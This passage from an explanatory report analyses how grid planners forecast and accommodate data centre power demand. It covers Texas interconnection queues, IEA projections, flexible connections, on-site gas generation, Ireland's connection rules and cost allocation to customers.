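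Sites also differ in how soon they begin computing after the power comes on. Half of the Texas cloud sites started within 88 days, but a tenth took 1,042 days or more. At least half of the six AI sites started immediately, but one or two took about two years. Planners therefore need to estimate a site's demand for each year, because a site with a contract for 2028 may add little to the peak until 2030 or later.

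For the share drawn at the peak, Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the sites' demand between 4 and 6 p.m. on summer weekdays. They estimated that all data centres and cryptocurrency mines in ERCOT's area drew 2.8 GW at those hours in 2025, with 10.2 GW installed:

2.8 GW ÷ 10.2 GW ≈ 27%.

This combines the last two factors in the formula. If utilisation is 45%, the share drawn at the peak is about 61%. The split is rough, because installed capacity and approved connections aren't quite the same.

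A share of 61% is surprisingly low for buildings that run day and night. Cryptocurrency mines are part of the reason. They made up 51% of data centres' combined highest draw in Texas in 2025, and many switch off on summer afternoons, when power is expensive and their use affects what they pay for transmission. AI and cloud sites have less reason to stop, so their share is probably closer to 95%. On a grid without mines, a planner who used the 27% from Texas would risk underestimating the peak.

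### How forecasters discount the requests

ERCOT builds its long-term forecast partly from the large projects that utilities report to it. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) puts peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, about four times its grid's record demand. Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive, expected actual growth to be lower, and ERCOT described the forecast as "not a prediction of what will be built". In a letter reported by Texas Scorecard, a state news site, ERCOT told regulators that many of the projects may not arrive on time, at full scale or at all.

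ERCOT offered the regulators two ways to reduce the number. One used a historical realisation rate, the share of large computing sites that had switched on by 1 March 2026 out of those that developers had expected to do so. The other counted only projects that qualified in Batch Zero. The regulators chose Batch Zero in June, as ERCOT had recommended, because they wanted a forecast tied to specific projects that engineers would also plan lines for.

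The historical rate would have reflected what developers actually did, but projects due by March 2026 are mostly older and smaller than those now in the queue, so their success rate may not apply. A project can pass every Batch Zero study and still never find a tenant. Batch Zero has also taken longer than planned. ERCOT issued only provisional classifications in September because of the governor's audit, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026). ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) recommended holding back the new forecast until the classifications were final.

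The previous year's forecast used simpler discounts. In April 2025 utilities reported a total of 208 GW for 2030, and ERCOT cut this to 138 GW, according to *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth* by the energy consultancy Ascend Analytics. ERCOT assumed that new data centres would draw 49.8% of the power they requested and start about six months late. Ascend put the total at 120 GW, assuming delays and a 55.4% success rate for proposed projects.

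The totals include existing demand, so the cuts to growth are proportionally larger than the cuts to the totals. If existing demand makes up about 85 GW of each total, the utilities reported roughly 123 GW of growth, of which ERCOT kept 43% and Ascend kept 28%.

The summer of 2026 was an early test of ERCOT's forecasts. Its raw forecast for the year was as high as 112 GW, which it had adjusted to 90–98 GW, according to *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) from the American environmental group Sierra Club. Demand reached a record 91 GW on 22 July, the trade news site Utility Dive reported. This was near the bottom of the adjusted range, and the increase from the 2023 record of 85.5 GW was only about a fifth of what the raw forecast implied.

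One summer is weak evidence, since weather changes the Texas peak by several gigawatts. A forecast for the current year should also be the easiest to get right, because most of the relevant sites are already built. Rosenberg and colleagues found far more uncertainty for 2027. Their forecasts of installed data centre capacity in Texas that year range from 19 GW to 40 GW, mainly because they assume different delays. All the forecasts reach about 45 GW by 2030.

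### What developers are building

Developers are nonetheless building fast. The IEA reported in April 2026 that satellite images showed the capacity of large AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months. In November it reported a tenfold rise in two years. Tripling in 18 months is equivalent to growing just over fourfold in two years, so either construction sped up sharply during 2026 or the two figures cover different sites.

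Satellite tracking is useful because it doesn't rely on what developers say. Images can show cleared land, a finished roof or rows of cooling units, but not how many servers are inside, so they are better evidence for the realisation rate than for utilisation.

The images also show projects that haven't started. American developers plan about 47 GW of gas power at data centres, according to the IEA's June slides, and only about a fifth of the projects had reached land clearing or construction. The IEA expects 15–27 GW of such plants worldwide by 2030. Even if all of them were American, they would provide only between a third and just over half of the planned capacity.

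Electricity use has risen too. Alongside the 17% growth in all data centres' use in 2025, AI-focused data centres used 50% more than the year before. The total increase was about 70 TWh, which is an average of:

70,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 8 GW.

This is a large addition for one industry in one year, equal to twice Ireland's entire electricity use. But in Texas alone, ERCOT's queue grew by about 167 GW, about 20 times as much, between December 2024 and January 2026.

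Capital spending is stronger evidence than requests because companies have to part with the money. The large cloud companies and their newer rivals plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, according to the IEA, more than the United States invested in its whole energy sector in 2024. But some of the increase in spending is due to higher prices. Memory cost about ten times as much in early 2026 as in late 2024, so spending can grow much faster than the number of servers.

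### Why the IEA's projection barely moved

ERCOT's queue grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to an estimated 474 GW in August 2026. The IEA's central projection of data centres' electricity use in 2030 rose by less than 1% between April 2025 and April 2026, and in the November Outlook it was still only about 6% above the April 2025 figure.

The projection barely moved because the IEA's model starts with server shipments, not developers' plans. It counts the servers that manufacturers have shipped and those that the computer industry expects to ship over the next five years. A second application for the same campus doesn't raise these figures, because nobody orders a second set of chips for it. In the central case, yearly shipments of AI processors grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and by 2030 companies install about 20 GW of AI servers a year.

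Growing pipelines and investment gave the IEA reason to raise its projection, but it judged that shortages of memory, transformers and grid connections roughly offset them. Its high-growth case moved closer to the central one for the next few years because the same shortages would limit a stronger boom. The IEA sees a greater chance that demand will exceed the central case after 2030, when new factories and power lines should be ready.

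With this method, the IEA's projection will be too low if chipmakers expand faster than the industry expects, and the error might not be clear until the servers ship. Grid companies can't wait that long, because a transmission line takes longer to build than a chip factory.

Planned capacity is also closer to projected demand globally than in Texas. The IEA found that building every commercial data centre in the global pipeline at the start of 2026 would at least double installed capacity, and its central projection has data centres' electricity use doubling by 2030. The known projects are therefore broadly compatible with the projection if developers finish most of them, though some will open after 2030. Connection requests exceed projected demand by far more, which may be why the IEA wrote that pipelines alone are "not a reliable indicator of future demand".

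### Inflated plans or low forecasts

Most of the Texas evidence supports those who call the plans inflated. They worry that utilities will build power stations and lines for data centres that never open, and that households will pay for the construction. In the invented market, a utility that prepared for 9.3 GW and got 3.7 GW would have 5.6 GW of unneeded supply. Nationally, growth in electricity use is still modest. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that American use will rise by close to 2% in 2026, with data centres, air conditioning and industry all contributing.

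Others point out that forecasts have been too low before. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, expected American data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020. It later estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and 176 TWh in 2023. But forecasts have also been too high. In January 2024 the IEA said that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency could together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026, a level it now expects data centres to reach only around 2030.

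A utility that builds too much capacity can often use the excess later as other demand grows, although its customers pay for it in the meantime. A utility that builds too little may have to refuse connections for years or run with too small a reserve. This difference is a good reason to plan for somewhat more demand than the most likely outcome, but not for every request in the queue.

Planners have reason to expect trouble even if they doubt most of the requests. If Dominion's customers in Virginia build only the 10 GW covered by signed supply agreements, at 70% utilisation and 95% at the peak, they will add about 6.7 GW, or 28% of the zone's current peak. If only 27% of the 10 GW became peak demand, the share that Rosenberg and colleagues' figures give for Texas and probably too low for Virginia, the increase would still be 2.7 GW, or 11%. That would take up most of a 15% reserve margin,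 without counting the other 37 GW on Dominion's list.

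## Ways to serve data centres without raising the grid's peak as much

A data centre adds to the peak only the power it draws from the grid during peak hours. In the hypothetical market with a 10 GW peak, the finished sites were likely to add 3.7 GW. If all of them could draw a quarter less during those hours, they would add about 2.8 GW. They would have to hold the cut through every hour when demand would otherwise exceed the grid's limit, because cutting only in the highest hour would make the next-highest hour the peak.

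Muthiah and Parmar (2026), consultants at ICF, wrote in *How load flexibility buys time for America’s data center boom* that developers in markets short of power increasingly have to bring either their own supply or this kind of flexibility.

### Less computing, batteries or generators

Operators can postpone computing work, slow it down or send it to another data centre. They can pause a training run for two hours after saving its progress, but they can't do that with card payments. They can also turn down the cooling for a short time, although this usually saves less power.

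The IEA lists several obstacles to cutting computing. In a shared building, the owner often can't see what the tenants are running, so it doesn't know which jobs could wait. Its contracts may penalise it for any interruption. Idle computers are also expensive. An advanced AI data centre costs at least $40 billion per gigawatt, and about 80% of data centre investment goes on computers and other items unrelated to energy. Spread over five years, that comes to roughly:

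$40 billion × 0.8 ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $730,000 per hour.

The electricity for that hour costs about $60,000 at the lowest prices large industrial users pay in Texas. A payment for cutting demand would have to be more than ten times the normal price of power to cover the cost of the idle equipment. This helps explain why the IEA expects developers to respond better to a faster grid connection than to payments.

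Batteries can replace grid power during a shortage, so the computing carries on. Ordinary backup batteries last only a few minutes, until the diesel generators start. A 300 MW site needs 600 megawatt-hours of storage to stay off the grid for two hours. If the shortage lasts four hours, those batteries run out halfway through. They then have to recharge, preferably at night. Data centres worldwide had about 5 GW of these longer-lasting batteries in 2025, and the IEA expects 20–25 GW by 2030.

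Most data centres also have diesel generators that could carry their whole load, but exhaust is the main obstacle to running them at peak times. American federal rules allow emergency engines to run for at most 50 hours a year outside emergencies, testing and maintenance, and only for certain purposes. Developers who want to generate power for longer mostly choose natural gas.

### How a flexible connection works

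A grid company grants a flexible connection on condition that the user draws less power when the grid is short of capacity. Suppose a 300 MW data centre has a firm right to 200 MW and a flexible right to the other 100 MW. When a power line or the whole system nears capacity, the grid operator limits the site to 200 MW. The site then slows its computing or draws on its batteries to stay within that limit until the operator lifts it.

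The notice depends on the problem. Operators can usually forecast a cold evening a day ahead, but a line can fail without warning. Three schemes in force in 2026 show how much the terms vary:

| Scheme | Who gives the signal | Notice | Hours of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Interruptible Program, California | The local utility | 15–30 minutes | At most 180 a year |
| 85% contract, Netherlands | TenneT, the national grid operator | The day before | At most 15% of the year, or about 1,310 |
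| Controllable loads, Texas | ERCOT | A new instruction every five minutes | No fixed limit; the customer names the price at which it will cut |

The Dutch contract lets customers connect to a full grid, while the other two mainly reward customers who are already connected. Customers in the Californian scheme pay a penalty for every kilowatt-hour they use above their agreed level during a cut. A penalty doesn't guarantee that customers will reduce their use, so some grid companies also require the ability to disconnect the site themselves, as Texas Senate Bill 6 does for new large users.

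Some utilities offer flexibility as a temporary arrangement. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), describes an arrangement in which a customer who pays for firm service would accept cuts only until the grid company finished the necessary upgrades. The study also describes Flex Connect, a pilot in which the Californian utility PG&E connects some large users sooner if they use less when the local system is full.

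American regulators have begun to approve similar terms for data centres. FERC has approved a non-firm transmission service for large loads in SPP's area, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. A Texas order of July 2026 requires a data centre next to a wind farm to cut its demand rapidly in grid emergencies, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026). The order also limits the site's part in demand response schemes, which pay customers to use less, presumably so that it can't be paid for cuts it already has to make.

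*Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June 2026 that utilities and the largest data centre companies were still looking for shared operating guidelines. A developer who doesn't know how often its power use will be cut can't easily promise customers a level of service. Seyed Madaeni, who runs the energy company Verse, argues that projects with predictable, controllable and financially secure demand should have a clearer path to a connection (Madaeni, 2026, *Data centers don’t need special treatment to get power faster*). That seems fair as long as the grid company tests the control before relying on it. The IEA's estimate that up to 1,600 GW of queued projects could connect in the near term relies partly on flexible connections, so it depends a lot on whether users keep to the terms of those connections.

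### The Duke University estimate

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand the United States could serve without new power stations if the new users accepted brief cuts to their grid supply. They used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which account for about 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they found the highest summer and winter demand over those years and treated these as the most the system could supply.

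They then added a constant load to every hour. Whenever the total passed the seasonal limit, they counted the excess as energy the new users would have to give up. They adjusted the size of the new load until the energy given up per year, averaged over the nine years, equalled a chosen share of what the load would use in a year at full power.

| Energy the new load gives up | Room for new load | Hours with some cut, per year | Average length of a cut |
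|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The first row has cuts in about 1% of the year's hours but a loss of only 0.25% of the energy, because most cuts are partial. A quarter of a per cent of the year is about 22 hours at full power. Spread over 85 hours, that is an average cut of:

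22 ÷ 85 ≈ 26% of the new load.

At the $730,000 an hour estimated above, 22 hours of idle equipment would cost a 1 GW site about $16 million a year. This is tiny compared with the cost of the site, and a developer would probably be glad to accept it in exchange for connecting a year earlier.

The 76 GW equals about 10% of the country's peak demand, but it is spread across all the areas. At the 1% level, PJM has room for 23.6 GW, about half of the 47 GW on Dominion's list alone. ERCOT has room for 14.7 GW, against nearly 390 GW of data centre requests. Installed data centre capacity in ERCOT's area grew by about 3 GW in the year to July 2025, and at that pace 14.7 GW would take almost five years to fill. Flexibility could therefore make room for several years of actual construction, but not for everything developers have planned.

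The main objection is that the calculation assumes power can flow freely within each area. Spare generation doesn't help a data centre behind a full line or substation. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results don't accurately estimate how much load the system could take. They also leave out how quickly power stations can start and change their output. But they don't count the reserve margin above past peaks, which makes their estimate more cautious.

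A flexible data centre can also relieve a power line that is at capacity, but only if the signal telling it to cut its power use is based on the load on that line. Demand in a district may peak at different hours from demand across the whole system, and a site might have to cut its use far more often for one than for the other. Growing demand from homes and factories would also use up some of the spare capacity.

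The IEA reached a similar result for the world. If data centres were flexible for 0.1–1% of the hours in a year, existing systems would have room for all the new data centre capacity it projects to 2035. The projection covers only what the IEA expects developers to build, which in markets such as Texas is much less than they have proposed.

### Trials at working data centres

The best-documented trial took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. The software company Emerald AI controlled 256 AI chips at an Oracle data centre and cut their power use by 25% for three hours while demand on the local grid was high. The team had labelled each computing job by how much it could be delayed. The software slowed or paused the less urgent jobs and left the urgent ones alone, and every job stayed within its agreed limits. Power use fell over about 15 minutes, which is much easier for a grid to handle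 than the sudden losses of load in Virginia.

The trial's 256 chips and their servers draw at most about 200 kilowatts, so the cut was around 50 kilowatts. The large AI sites that the IEA follows average about 540 MW, some 2,700 times the trial's maximum draw. In December 2025 Emerald AI and National Grid, the British network company, cut the power of another small group of chips in London by up to 40%. Both trials are good evidence that software can lower an AI cluster's power without stopping urgent work, but weaker evidence that it can do so across a whole campus, where a single training run may take up most of the chips and many tenants may have strict contracts.

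According to Norris and colleagues, Google has reduced non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the southeastern United States, Europe and Taiwan. In 2025 it agreed with two American utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), to reduce machine-learning work when they ask. Google has published little about the size of its cuts, so it is hard to tell how large a reduction planners could count on.

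Larger cuts have come from sites where the computing can stop. One cryptocurrency company in Texas at times reduced its load by 95%, and in one month earned more from demand response than from mining Bitcoin. AI companies are unlikely to copy this because, unlike a Bitcoin mine, they have customers waiting for answers. They could more easily follow some of the data centres that work with the energy company Enel X in North America, Ireland and elsewhere. These switch from the grid to their own batteries and generators within minutes, without interrupting the computing.

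### Generating power on site

Developers were planning roughly 100 GW of gas-fired generation at data centres when the IEA published its April 2026 report, all but about 13 GW of it in the United States. Only 5.6 GW was under construction. The planned total is about twice the 47 GW in the IEA's June slides, which probably cover only the plants the agency can track by satellite.

The satellite images show slow progress. The share of capacity tracked by the IEA that was still at the pre-construction stage fell from nearly 90% in February 2025 to 75% a year later, while the completed share stayed at about 5%.

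A site without a grid connection has to build far more generation than it uses, because turbines break down and need maintenance. Suppose a 1 GW data centre has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are available at a given moment is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The site would be short of power 40% of the time. With 15 turbines, it would be short for an average of about 28 minutes a year if breakdowns were independent, while many operators aim for five minutes or less. The IEA says each gigawatt of demand needs 1.3–1.7 GW of capacity or more. Even that much capacity doesn't protect against a fault in the one gas pipeline that feeds every turbine.

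The spare turbines make the power expensive. At 85% availability, the IEA estimates an average cost of $180–220 per megawatt-hour over a plant's life, against grid prices as low as $60 in Texas and Louisiana. In Europe, where gas costs more, it estimates $190–300, while industrial users in the European Union pay about $150 on average. For a 1 GW site in Texas running at 70% of full power, the difference would be at least:

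6.1 million MWh × $120 ≈ $740 million a year.

That is under 2% of what the site costs to build, so a developer may well pay it to open earlier. But new turbines can take five years or more to arrive. The leading manufacturers can make 50–60 GW a year, and American buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. Only about a tenth of those orders were for data centres' own power plants, so developers are competing with utilities that need the same machines. A developer who orders a large turbine today may wait as long for it as for a grid connection, though smaller engines and fuel cells are alternatives.

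Sites with their own turbines also need batteries, even if they never use them to reduce the grid's peak. In one case the IEA cites, part of a data centre went from drawing 6 MW to drawing 30 MW in a quarter of a second, whereas a fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output.

Emissions depend mostly on the type of plant. Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat, so a turbine that is 40% efficient emits about 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. The 1 GW site would emit about 3 million tonnes a year, not counting methane leaks. The American grid averages a little under 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, about the same as the best large gas plants. Turbines also emit nitrogen oxides, which matter more than carbon dioxide to the people living nearby.

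Many developers treat on-site gas as a temporary supply until they can connect to the grid. The largest project so far to rely mainly on its own power, in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of turbines and scaled them back after getting a 150 MW grid connection and 150 MW of batteries. If such a site keeps some turbines and agrees to run them during peak hours, it can use the grid for most of the year and add little to the peak.

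The IEA expects on-site gas to serve 9–20 GW of data centre demand worldwide by 2030, after allowing for the spare turbines. In the United States, it would cover 6–13% of the growth in data centre capacity. Most new sites will still depend on the grid.

### Ireland's conditions for new connections

The conditions that replaced Ireland's pause in December 2025 apply to all new data centre applications, according to *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

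Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), requires generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the maximum power a data centre asks to import. The plant must also sell into the wholesale electricity market so that other customers can benefit from it. The requirement to provide plant that can run on demand applies to connections of 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 MW) or more, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026).

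To get a connection above 10 megavolt-amperes, a data centre must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from additional renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). Projects that already have state support don't count. The developer has six years to comply fully, and Matheson says the period starts when the site's connection goes live.

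A 100 MW data centre running at 80% of full power uses about 700 GWh a year, so it would need 560 GWh from new renewables. Irish onshore wind farms produce about 28% of their maximum output over a year, so this would take roughly 230 MW of turbines. The turbines wouldn't necessarily help at the peak, because the developer has to match the data centre's use over a year rather than hour by hour. On a still winter evening, the grid would depend on the matching generation or storage. A gas plant could run all evening, but a two-hour battery of the same power would run out after two hours at full output.

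The grid companies must also judge whether each site is in a constrained location, instead of treating a broad region as full. This could allow some connections around Dublin where a substation has room. The new conditions don't affect contracts that developers already hold. EirGrid expects those contracts alone to raise data centres' share of Irish electricity demand from 22% in 2024 to 31% in 2034.

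### Who pays for a larger grid

When flexibility and on-site power aren't enough, the grid company has to expand the grid. It can fairly easily charge a data centre for a substation that no one else uses. Agreeing who benefits from larger regional upgrades is much harder because they serve many customers, often in several states, according to an expert interviewed for *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), an article about Google's deal with the utility AES Indiana.

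Utilities or regulators in 24 American states have approved or proposed special terms for large users, including deposits, exit fees and minimum bills that can last up to 20 years. In November 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reported one of the latest deals on such terms. Hydro-Québec in Canada has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large users now pay.

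Minimum bills protect other customers only while they last. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines and a substation for one data centre and recovers the cost in equal parts over 40 years. If the data centre closes after 14 years, the length of Dominion's minimum payments, 26 years of costs remain:

$500 million × 26 ÷ 40 = $325 million.

If no new user takes over the capacity, a utility with one million other customers would have to recover an average of $325 from each, plus financing costs. If the data centre never opened and its developer had signed no commitment, the bill would be $500 each. Deposits matter in the second case because a developer set up for a single project may have no money to pay. American regulators can refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending they judge imprudent, and the utility's shareholders then bear the loss. But a utility that built in good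 faith on a signed contract has a strong case for passing on the cost.

Customers can also pay for demand that never arrives even when no one builds a line for it. PJM's capacity auctions rely on a forecast of future peaks, which may include duplicate or speculative data centres. Prices reached the regulatory cap in the two latest auctions the IEA examined. PJM's independent market monitor named projected data centre demand as a key cause, though delays to new power stations and changes in the auction rules also contributed. If some of the data centres don't open, customers don't get the extra money back.

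Large technology companies have signed a voluntary pledge with the federal government to keep these costs off household bills, but few states legally require data centres to cover their full costs. Georgia's legislators dropped a bill that would have banned utilities from passing the costs on to other customers.

New demand doesn't always raise bills. The IEA found no clear link between growth in demand and retail prices across American states, EU countries and three Asian markets from 2019 to 2024, although averages for whole states or countries can hide local increases. A data centre that uses spare capacity and pays its share of fixed costs can lower everyone else's bills. But if a data centre buys less from the grid because it generates power on site, and keeps its connection as a backup, the utility may have to recover more of the network's cost from other users, unless it charges the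 site for the capacity it reserves.
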